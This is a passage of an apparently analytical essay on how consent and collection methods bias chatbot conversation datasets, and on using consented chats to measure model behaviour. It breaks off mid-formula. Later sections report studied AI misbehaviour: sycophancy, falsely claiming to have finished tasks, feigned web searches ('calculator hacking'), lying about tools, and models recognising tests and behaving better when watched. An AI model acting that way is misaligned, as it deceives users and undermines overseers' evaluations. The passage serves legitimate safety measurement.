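- People who agree to AI training may differ from people who refuse.
- Knowing about the training may change how people behave.
- Reading about how an AI will use the data may change behavior further.

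The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore costs money, so the rejection rate measures how much people will pay to uphold fairness.

In the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues told only some participants that their choices would train an AI for future participants. They also varied whether people could opt in to the training and whether they could read details about it. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the details. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like those who knew nothing about the training, so neither agreeing to it nor knowing about it seemed to change behavior on its own. Those who read the details rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment,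 people spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and their behavior changed about as much.

Because most people agreed, the consent step could do little to select unusual participants. The result might differ under a rule that only a tenth of users accepted. Reading was also voluntary, and people who care more about fairness or AI may have been more likely to read. The difference between readers and non-readers could therefore partly reflect differences that existed before anyone read anything.

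The same team ran five earlier experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news report from WashU, the researchers' university. Players who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to seek a fair share of the payout, even at a cost to themselves. The newer results suggest that a notice changes behavior only if people take it in, and people may be more likely to take in a game's instructions than a consent screen.

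If chatbot users respond in the same way, most people who consent will click through the notice and chat as usual, while a few will read it and write with the training in mind. The consented data will then include some conversations that the notice has changed. This problem is distinct from selection bias and would remain even if everyone agreed to share.

A small chatbot experiment gives some support for this. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks in an interface modeled on ChatGPT. At first, none disguised any personal information or looked for the training opt-out or memory setting, which were under the profile icon. When the researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details and displayed both settings, every participant disguised some information, eight explored the settings and five used at least one.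 *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) also tested a privacy panel, and one participant described starting to remove or fake private details in prompts after the study. The ten-person experiment is too small to establish how common any of this is, but it suggests that many users would withhold more if an interface reminded them.

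### What sharers leave out

The Character.AI donors chose which conversations to submit, and the browser extension let them black out sensitive passages first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the donated chats selective. A regression on survey answers can't detect that selection, because it compares people and includes no data on the conversations donors withheld.

*Donate or Create* (2025) provides rare evidence that what people are asked to share affects whether they share it. The researchers asked some people for their own social media posts about a particular emotion and asked others to make up new posts. People asked for real posts dropped out more often, and they finished most often when the emotion was joy. The emotion made no difference among people inventing posts. Those who declined to share real posts mentioned privacy, but also said they had no posts expressing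 the emotion, and the researchers favor the second reason. That reason would carry less weight with chatbots, because people who have told a chatbot about their grief or fear have such conversations to share, so any reluctance would be more clearly about privacy.

Deletion is fairly common. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users and found that 31% had deleted chat history at some point and 27% had removed sensitive information from a prompt. How much deletion biases the data depends on which chats users delete, which these figures don't cover. A user who clears everything once a month contributes less data but may bias it very little. Someone who deletes only a conversation about a miscarriage removes the kind of chat that a study of health questions needs.

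Information that people never type is a different problem. A fifth of the respondents were not at all willing to tell a chatbot about their health and medical history, even if it was relevant to their task. The share was a third for personal lives and relationships, and 93% for banking details. These omissions don't make the data less representative of the conversations people actually have, but they matter if a researcher treats the conversations as a record of people's problems. Someone who asks about a headache without mentioning a diagnosis, for example, looks otherwise healthy. Redacted conversations still count toward the total, but software that sorts chats by subject may put them in the wrong category once the revealing words are gone.

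Who donates and what they remove can bias the data in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users are open and half are reserved, and that both groups chat equally often. Emotional chats make up 30% of the open users' conversations and 10% of the reserved users', so the true share is 20%. If 30% of the open users and 15% of the reserved users donate everything, the donated share is (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.15), or about 23%. If all the donors first remove half of their emotional chats, the share falls to about 13%. A study could correctly find that donors are more open than average and still underestimate emotional use by about a third.

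It is unclear how often users hold chats back because of their subject, but one survey experiment found little sign that people object more to sharing some subjects than others. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate short scenarios in which somebody shared their conversations, with seven details varied at random. Participants rated sharing their health chats about as appropriate as sharing all their chats, and neither the type of recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. They cared more about whether anyone had told them about the collection and whether the data had been anonymized and stripped of personal details.

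Even these effects were small, at most about four points on a 100-point scale, and the average rating for appropriateness was only 38. People who rate nearly every scenario low can't rate the health scenarios much lower. The scenarios were also imaginary, so they have the same weakness as hypothetical questions about donation, and rating "conversations about health" in general is easier than handing over one's own. The experiment is some evidence against strong selection by topic, but it's weaker evidence than a comparison of shared and unshared chats would be.

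### Whether a training setting reveals a preference

On commercial services, most users share by leaving a setting alone, which is weak evidence that they agree to share. When Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people, only 61 (29%) knew that they could opt out of model training, and 15 (7%) had done so. The 150 who didn't know could hardly have expressed a preference through the setting. If all 15 who opted out were among the 61 who knew, about a quarter of the informed users had opted out. Telling everyone about the option might not raise the overall rate to a quarter, though, because people who dislike the idea of training have more reason to find out about the setting.

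Many respondents also misunderstood what opting out does. When the researchers showed them a mock-up of the setting, 54% correctly answered that opting out would keep their data out of future training but would not remove what the model had already learned from it. Another 36% expected the model to lose those learned patterns, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway. Someone in the last group might leave the setting on out of resignation rather than consent, because turning it off seems pointless. Someone who expects opting out to erase what the model has learned may put off the decision, believing they can reverse everything later.

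Survey evidence also suggests that many people don't mind companies training on their chats. About three-quarters of the British respondents had already heard of the practice, and 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about it. It worried them less than any of the other nine scenarios in the survey, which included leaked databases and the use of chats in credit scores. So a good part of the inaction probably reflects indifference to training, even if few users knew they had an alternative.

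Tran and colleagues appear to contradict this, since 82% of their participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and social media posts. Nearly half had still asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, and about a quarter for mental health support. But a user who would be horrified if an employer read a chat may not mind its use as one of millions of training examples. Participants also rated the sharing of their chats about equally appropriate whether they had been asked for consent in advance or merely informed. This suggests that they would accept an opt-out rule about as readily as an opt-in rule, provided that they knew about it.

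A single switch also hides what people would choose if they had more options. Wildemann and Ambach gave some of their Swiss participants a dashboard that let them limit how researchers used their chats and for how long. It didn't change the donation rate, but the people who had it felt more in control and used it to set restrictions. Without it, they would presumably have appeared as donors with no reservations.

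All of these opt-out figures are self-reported and may be unreliable. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, 11% said yes. Chat histories from 408 weekly ChatGPT users on the same site showed that 68% had done so. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT every week, but even if every yes came from them, just 18% of the weekly users would have said yes. Respondents may have forgotten, interpreted the question more narrowly or preferred not to admit it. A developer could measure its opt-out rate far better by checking its own users' settings.

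If the true opt-out rate is near 7%, opting out can only moderately distort the figures for common uses. Suppose that health makes up 20% of the chats from people who left the setting on, and that people who opted out chat just as much. The true share would be just under 26% if those who opted out talked only about health, and a little under 19% if they never mentioned it. The relative distortion can be much larger for rare subjects. A subject that makes up 1% of the available chats could make up as much as 8% of the full set, and the conversations that people have most reason to keep out of training, such as those about a crime or a suicidal crisis, are likely to be among the rare ones.

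## How the collection route changes the picture of what users need

The mix of uses differs between datasets of chatbot conversations by far more than a 7% opt-out rate could explain. For example, creative writing makes up 21.6% of conversations among occasional users of WildChat, but only 3.5% among occasional users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Possible reasons for such gaps include users' refusal to share and differences in product, date, definitions and whether researchers count people, conversations or messages.

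### WildChat and Bing Copilot

Researchers have used WildChat to study how people talk to chatbots, to train models and to build benchmarks, so it matters whose conversations it contains. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts about 2.6 million users in a later release of WildChat, nearly 95% of whom have a single conversation. Only 837 have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. WildChat counts each network address as a user, so the true share of one-time visitors is probably lower.

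A few very active users supply much of the content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* classified the 573,453 English conversations in the first release and found that 34% asked for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. With only one conversation counted per user, the share fell to 7.1%, which is the better guide to how many people want a chatbot to write stories.

Many of the later entries are copies of a template rather than ordinary conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) defines a template as a group of at least 100 conversations that begin with the same 500 characters, and finds that templates account for 39% of the later release. The most common one, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character in a group chat for an online game. Others are for labeling names in financial texts or tidying up lists of ingredients. Nine of the ten most common templates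 arrived in bursts after September 2024, when people were evidently connecting their own software to the free service. A researcher who counted every conversation equally would give these scripts as much weight as more than a million people who each visited once.

Hicke and Tomlinson therefore used only the earlier conversations for their main analysis. They compared them with English-language Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, which Microsoft analyzed under its general privacy statement, so users did not have to volunteer. The table shows some of the subjects that occasional users, those active on one to ten days, brought to each service:

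| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |

WildChat users as a whole most closely resemble the most active Copilot users, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the dataset overrepresents proficient "power" users. This is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even the most active Copilot users devoted only 6.4% of their conversations to creative writing. The products were also very different. Copilot was part of a search engine, and 62% of its tasks at the start of the study were simple factual lookups. WildChat offered GPT-4 free and without an account, which would appeal to people who wanted a lot of long stories. The comparison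 is good evidence that WildChat is a poor guide to ordinary Copilot use, but we can't tell how much of the difference arose because WildChat users had to agree to share their conversations.

### Complete histories from donors

Donated histories show what the same people do over months or years, which WildChat mostly can't. *Bowling with ChatGPT* compared its 300 donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges over 16.6 hours, while the WildChat users' averaged 2.6 exchanges over 0.4 hours. Both groups were heavy users, so the amount of use is unlikely to explain the difference. A likelier reason is that ChatGPT keeps conversations in the user's account, where people can resume them days later.

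Personal subjects are common in the donated conversations. Health is the largest topic (10.1%), followed by finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). These figures describe heavy users who accepted payment for their histories. Donors discussed a wider range of topics over time, so newer or lighter users might bring fewer of these subjects to ChatGPT.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a broader sample from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and the rest were divided about evenly between work and coursework. In India the work share was 18.5%, compared with 27% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the lower share to a younger sample with more students, and note that relatively few people on Clickworker hold salaried office jobs. The finding that most use is personal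 is more robust, since it held in every age group.

Recruitment may have affected the topics too. When software grouped the conversations by similarity, earning money online was among the five largest topics in both India (5.7%) and Pakistan (5.9%). All the donors came from a site where people earn money online, so other ChatGPT users in these countries are probably less interested in the subject. There is no equally obvious reason to doubt that Urdu–English translation in Pakistan (7.2%) and current affairs in Nigeria (7.0%) are common topics. Neither would be visible in OpenAI's published categories, which count translation as writing and combine current affairs with every other kind of information seeking.

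Complete histories also help separate changes in behavior from changes in who uses the product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared donors' first three active months with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The proportion of expressive conversations, in which people mainly share emotions, statements or reflections, rose by 13.7 percentage points overall and increased for 81% of the 449 users in the comparison. On Copilot, by contrast, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual habits barely changed and the overall trends came mostly from new users who behaved differently.

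The two findings may be compatible, because the Copilot study lasted only six months and ended in September 2024. But the donors had to be active ChatGPT users when they joined the donation study, so the data could not include people who had tried talking to ChatGPT about their feelings, disliked it and left. The rise among all users may therefore have been smaller.

### Conversations that users published

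Yan and colleagues sorted the messages in ShareChat into the same broad topics that OpenAI uses, so we can compare three collection routes for ChatGPT. Seeking information accounts for 34.2% of messages in the publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, 22.0% of the conversations from the four-country donors and, as *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports, 21.3% in OpenAI's 2025 study. Writing accounts for about 10%, 21.5% and 28.1%, respectively.

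Selection is a plausible explanation, since people have more reason to share an interesting answer than an email that ChatGPT polished for them. But Yan and colleagues also used a much smaller model to sort the messages. It agreed with human labels 82% of the time and put 19% of requests under "other" or "unknown", which may include some writing requests.

The choice of products also affects the results. Information seeking made up 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, which is built around web search. Yan and colleagues report an average of 39.6% across the five platforms, but the figure would be about 36% if every message counted equally, because most of the messages come from ChatGPT.

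ShareChat's conversations average 4.62 exchanges, compared with 1.61 in WildChat and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's short conversations seem to be the exception, since the ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat average 5.28 exchanges, close to the 6.0 for the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, who handed over everything. The difference in length is therefore weak evidence that people publish only their longest and best conversations. The difference in toxicity is better evidence of self-censorship. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic and 6.05% in WildChat, although people may also have gone to WildChat because it let them say such things without an account.

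### OpenAI's figures and the people they leave out

OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, is the usual benchmark for all of these datasets because it draws on the company's own records. Chatterji and colleagues describe their sample as representative, but it represents a restricted population. The study and the later Signals series leave out much the same people and conversations, and the omissions could affect the results in different ways:

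- Users who opted out of training, whose subjects nobody outside OpenAI can check.
- Users who gave an age under 18, so the figures can't show how much teenagers rely on ChatGPT for schoolwork or company.
- Deleted conversations, which may include the most embarrassing or distressing ones.
- Deactivated and banned accounts, whose absence makes misuse look rarer than it is.
- Business accounts, which would raise the share of work.

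OpenAI's October 2026 update of Signals, which covers data up to September 2026, also excludes Codex, the company's coding agent. A programmer who switches from asking ChatGPT for code to using Codex disappears from the technical figures, even if they program with AI as much as before. This is a problem for United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, which treats the idea that everyone uses AI to code as a myth because only 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study involved programming. That figure reasonably describes individual ChatGPT accounts at the time, but much professional programming happens elsewhere.

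OpenAI's move from sampling conversations in the 2025 study to sampling messages in Signals also affects the reported shares. If a share p of conversations concern some subject, and they average L₁ messages while the others average L₀, then:

share of messages = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

Suppose that 2% of conversations are emotional and average 12 messages, while the rest average 4. The 2025 study's method would give an emotional share of 2%. Sampling all messages equally would give (0.02 × 12) / (0.02 × 12 + 0.98 × 4), or about 5.8%, from the same conversations. If emotional conversations were shorter than the rest, their share of messages would be below 2%.

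The difference is largest for people who never start a new chat. In *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility*, David Deming, a co-author of the 2025 study, writes that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics. The study's method gives a companion-like thread of 2,000 messages no more weight than a one-message chat about the boiling point of water, while the Signals method gives it 2,000 times as much. Neither method counts people, so neither shows how many users have such a thread.

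Volunteered conversations also affect OpenAI's figures. No researcher reads the sampled messages, so OpenAI classifies them with software, which it tested against human judgments of WildChat conversations. A classifier that handles WildChat's stories and programming questions well might do worse on a message about a divorce, and a test on WildChat would be unlikely to reveal this.

### How common is emotional support?

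Estimates of how often people turn to chatbots for emotional support or company range from under 2% to a third. In OpenAI's 2025 study, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. Anthropic's 2025 study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, meaning the user came with an emotional or psychological need.

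In its 2025 analysis of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shared links, the *Washington Post* found that a higher share, about 10%, appeared to involve emotions. According to *ChatGPT usage*, a set of notes on the analysis, the newspaper used AI to classify a random sample of 2,000 from 47,000 English conversations dating from June 2024 onward. The margin of sampling error was about 1.3 percentage points.

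In surveys, researchers ask people directly how they use AI. In a July 2025 poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked American adults whether they used AI for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked roughly 2,000 British adults whether they had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year.

| Source | Result | Unit | What counts | Population |
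|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.9% | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | Adults with individual ChatGPT accounts who had not opted out of training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2.9% | Conversations | Personal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, romantic or sexual role-play | Claude Free and Pro accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Under 0.5% | Conversations | Companionship and role-play only | Claude Free and Pro accounts |
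| *Washington Post*, 2025 | About 10% | Conversations | Discussing feelings, asking about the chatbot's feelings, addressing it romantically | Publicly shared ChatGPT chats in English |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 5.7% | Conversations | Mental health as the topic | 300 heavy ChatGPT users |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 14.2% | Exchanges | ChatGPT in the role of a companion | 300 heavy ChatGPT users |
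| AP-NORC, 2025 | 16% | People | Using AI for companionship | US adults |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 33% in a year, 8% weekly, 4% daily | People | Using AI for emotional purposes | UK adults |

Much of the range in estimates comes from whether a study counts messages or users. If every user sends 100 messages a month, and a third of users each send six emotional ones, then 2% of messages are emotional but 33% of users have sent one. A survey of users and a study of messages could therefore report different figures and both be correct.

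*Bowling with ChatGPT* shows the same effect in real data. The companion role made up 14.2% of all exchanges in the study, but only 9.1% of the average donor's exchanges in mid-2025. This suggests that a few donors with many such exchanges raised the overall figure. By then, nearly 70% of donors were using ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month.

United Nations University also cites the 1.9% figure to call it a myth that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion. But if people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million. Many people could therefore be relying on ChatGPT for support, even though most messages are about something else.

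Different definitions produce very different estimates, even from the same people and conversations. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified 11.6% of their Brazilian donors' conversations as health-related and 17.2% of those as about emotional well-being, which is 2.0% of all the Brazilian conversations. Their general study of the same donors put 5.5% in a group about self-reflection and emotions, and classified roughly a fifth as expressive by the end of the period.

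The narrowest definitions probably miss much emotional support. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request for information, advice or help with a task. One user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. OpenAI defines an expressive message as one that asks for neither information nor a task, so this question would count as "asking". Its topic labels could also miss emotional support, because a question about coping with anxiety could easily be classed as self-care, which belongs to "practical guidance".

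Broad definitions have the opposite problem. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, role-play was the most common topic when ChatGPT acted as a companion, at 43.3%, followed by mental health at 24.3%. If those proportions hold for individual exchanges, ChatGPT acted as a companion on a mental health topic in about 3.5% of all exchanges, which is much closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. Similarly, Signals groups relationships with greetings, chitchat, games and role-play under "self-expression", so that category can't be compared directly with the 1.9%.

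Estimates also depend on the product and the date. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI donors sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of conversations, which is unsurprising on a service built around characters. Companion use also grew quickly on ChatGPT, so estimates from only a year apart may differ because behavior had changed. About 40% of the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used ChatGPT as a companion in May 2024.

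The effect of selection is harder to isolate. The *Washington Post* and OpenAI both studied ChatGPT, but the share of conversations the newspaper classed as emotional is five times as high as OpenAI's figure. Selection alone could produce that gap only if users published emotional conversations at nearly six times the rate of other conversations, which seems unlikely for such private material. The *Post* also used a much broader definition and counted whole conversations, so selection probably explains only a small part of the gap and may even have narrowed it.

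Opt-outs are unlikely to change OpenAI's estimate of 1.9% much. If 7% of users had opted out and they wrote about relationships three times as often as everyone else, the true share would be about 2.2%. Deletion could distort the estimate more, because users can choose which conversations to delete. If people deleted half of their messages about relationships and nothing else, the true share would be about 3.7%. That would be a serious error for anyone estimating the demand for emotional support, but smaller than the differences produced by using different definitions for the Brazilian donors.

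The surveys avoid this problem because people can mention conversations they have deleted. But they also include people who don't use chatbots, which lowers the percentages, and they rely on respondents to remember and admit what they did. Asking people about emotional support in a survey, then requesting permission to check their chat histories, would separate these explanations much better than another comparison of unrelated datasets.

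### The needs of people who do not use chatbots

Every conversation dataset leaves out people who don't use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), a position paper, notes that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. Developers rely mainly on the logs and preferences of current users to decide what models should be able to do. The paper argues that this neglects tasks that matter to non-users and could widen the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. In its case studies, non-users had different needs from current users, and some of those needs suggested new kinds of reasoning tasks for models.

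The share of people who have never used ChatGPT has surely fallen since then, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Suppose 10% of users and 30% of non-users would most like help with official paperwork. If users are 34% of the population, the true share for the whole population is 0.34 × 10% + 0.66 × 30%, or about 23%. In the chat logs, it would be 10% at best. This gap is called coverage error, and changing the consent rules can't fix it.

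The Copilot data are evidence that people who don't use chatbots might not want the same things as current users once they started. Between April and September 2024, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, mainly because the people who joined later behaved differently. They weren't yet using Copilot in April, so even a complete record of its conversations then would not have shown what they wanted. ChatGPT's users have changed as well. Chatterji and colleagues found that early adopters were disproportionately male, that the gap later narrowed dramatically, and that growth was fastest in lower-income countries.

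Even these newcomers may have different needs from people who still don't use chatbots. Some non-users may have no need that a chatbot could meet, while others may lack a suitable device, distrust the companies, or have tried a chatbot once and found it useless for what they wanted. Chat logs don't show which of these reasons apply, so researchers have to survey and interview non-users about what they need help with, whether or not a chatbot can do it yet.

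## Measuring a model's behavior and values from consented chats

Developers and outside researchers also use shared chats to estimate how often a model flatters users, invents facts or gives dangerous advice. Any such rate is an average over different kinds of conversation. If p₁ is the share of chats of one kind and r₁ is how often the model fails in them, and likewise for every other kind, then:

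overall failure rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary chats and 10% of chats with distressed users. If distressed chats are 10% of all conversations, the true failure rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%. If users share distressed chats half as often as other chats, those chats make up about 5.3% of the shared data, and the measured rate is 0.947 × 1% + 0.053 × 10%, or about 1.5%. A researcher who graded every shared reply perfectly would still underestimate the failure rate by more than a fifth.

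With two kinds of chat, the error in the measured failure rate equals the difference between one kind's share of consented chats and its share of all chats, multiplied by the difference between the two kinds' failure rates. If one kind makes up 5.3% of consented chats but 10% of all chats, and the model fails in 10% of those chats and 1% of the others, the error is (0.053 − 0.10) × (10% − 1%), or about −0.4 percentage points. The error would be zero if the model failed equally often in both kinds, even if people consented to share one kind more often than the other.

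The mix of chats can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model fails in 1.6% of ordinary chats and 3% of distressed ones. Its true failure rate is 1.74%, lower than the first model's 1.9%. But in the shared chats, the second model fails 1.67% of the time and the first only 1.48%. A developer who relied on the shared chats would choose the first model, even though it fails distressed users more than three times as often as the second.

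Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much the rate of a behavior can differ between subjects. In a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations, Anthropic found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Software classified 9% of these as sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed with or praised users too much. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationship chats were 12% of the 38,000, so they contributed 0.12 × 25% = 3 points of the 9, and the other subjects averaged about 6.8%. If only 6% of the chats had been about relationships, the overall rate would have been about 7.9% with no change in Claude's behavior.

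The formula can also help test whether pushback explains why Claude is more sycophantic in relationship chats. Anthropic reports that users pushed back in 21% of these chats, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of chats with pushback and 9% of those without. If those two rates applied to every subject, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship chats by only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9). Most of the gap between relationships and other subjects must therefore have another cause, such as pushback having a stronger effect in relationship chats.

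### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Before a developer releases a model, there are no real conversations with it to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, get around this by reusing conversations that people had with an earlier OpenAI model:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent production traffic, the conversations a deployed model is actually having with its users.
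2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them a prefix, and discard everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that the team isn't already tracking.
5. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, checks the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags in each category is the forecast.
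6. After the release, the team runs the same checks on the new model's production traffic and compares the results.

Some of the 20 categories concern forbidden content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and others concern deception and similar faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

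Each simulation stops after one new reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Prefixes from real conversations have a major advantage over invented tests, because models can often recognize a test and may behave better when they do. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations came from a test or from ordinary use, it classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% or higher for traditional evaluations. A consented sample with the wrong mix of subjects may therefore be a better guide to a model's behavior than a set of test questions.

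### How OpenAI scored the forecasts

Most misbehavior is so rare that errors in percentage points would all look tiny. Williams and colleagues therefore mainly report how many times too high or too low each forecast was:

error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error factor of 2 if the actual rate is 5 or 20. To avoid dividing by zero when a sample contains no cases, the team estimates each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of replies.

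For statistical tests, they use the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast made the observed number of cases less surprising. If p is the forecast rate, the score per reply is:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The two measures can disagree because the error factor weights rare and common faults equally, while the log-likelihood gives more weight to common ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and category. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

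OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did worse. They cover only forbidden content, where they predicted the direction of 7 out of 13 large changes, compared with 12 for the simulation. They also have an extreme version of the context problem, because OpenAI chose the prompts for causing failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average production traffic.

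For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, mostly because of its error on made-up facts. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation had predicted 127 and the rate for GPT-5.2 was 268. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

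OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the team registered some of them after the model was already in use. It registered the first forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, an error factor of 21. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own production traffic. They could then separate two causes:

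- The simulated environment differed from the real product. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its real ones shows this effect.
- Users were having different conversations. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies on the old and new prefixes shows this effect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error factor would have been about 2.5, so the change in conversations from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 usually mattered less, though it wasn't negligible. For the typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than rates varied between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation, but the conversations people brought probably changed too.

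### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's production traffic, so the company tested whether WildChat could replace it. Williams and colleagues used each of three models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for conversations from recent production traffic. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

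Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider analysis for OpenAI's alignment blog. The results look worse at first glance:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| WildChat conversations | 100,000 | About 100,000 |
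| Typical error | Average factor of 2.44 | 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11 |
| Correlation with actual rates | Positive | 0.65 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between their numbers and the paper's to the additional models. The category lists also differ slightly. Theirs includes biological risk, while the paper's includes sexual content about minors and signs that a model has detected a test. The two analyses also summarize errors differently. The factor of 2.44 is an average and the factor of 11 is at the high end of the range, so both could be true of the same predictions.

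The errors were far larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. These categories include lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those in the other categories, but this is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agent-related ones. Most likely, they calculated the averages in different ways, and a few enormous errors dominate the first one. WildChat is clearly weak in this area, but "37 times" probably doesn't describe a typical category.

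WildChat did much better at ranking models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. If so, the agreement gives little assurance about failures that occur only in rare and serious conversations.

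### Both samples came from people who consented

The production traffic in Williams and colleagues' study came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team also excluded Temporary Chats, business and employee accounts, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The same rules applied to the prefixes used to make the forecasts and to the conversations later used to check them.

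The WildChat test compares two consented samples, one from users who opted in to WildChat and one from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training. If opting in had filled WildChat with very unusual conversations, predictions based on it should have been much less accurate than they were. This is useful evidence that researchers can use an opt-in dataset in place of an opt-out one to roughly estimate ordinary failures.

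Agreement between the public chatbot sample and the sample of consented chats is no evidence that either represents the conversations missing from both. If distressed users avoid public chatbots and also turn off training or use Temporary Chat, the two samples will agree and both be wrong. Excluding chats with attachments has nothing to do with consent, but it could also hide certain failures, such as misreading a medical report a user uploaded.

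We can work out how much the missing chats might matter. Let m be the share of replies that are missing, and k the failure rate in those replies divided by the rate in the consented ones. Then:

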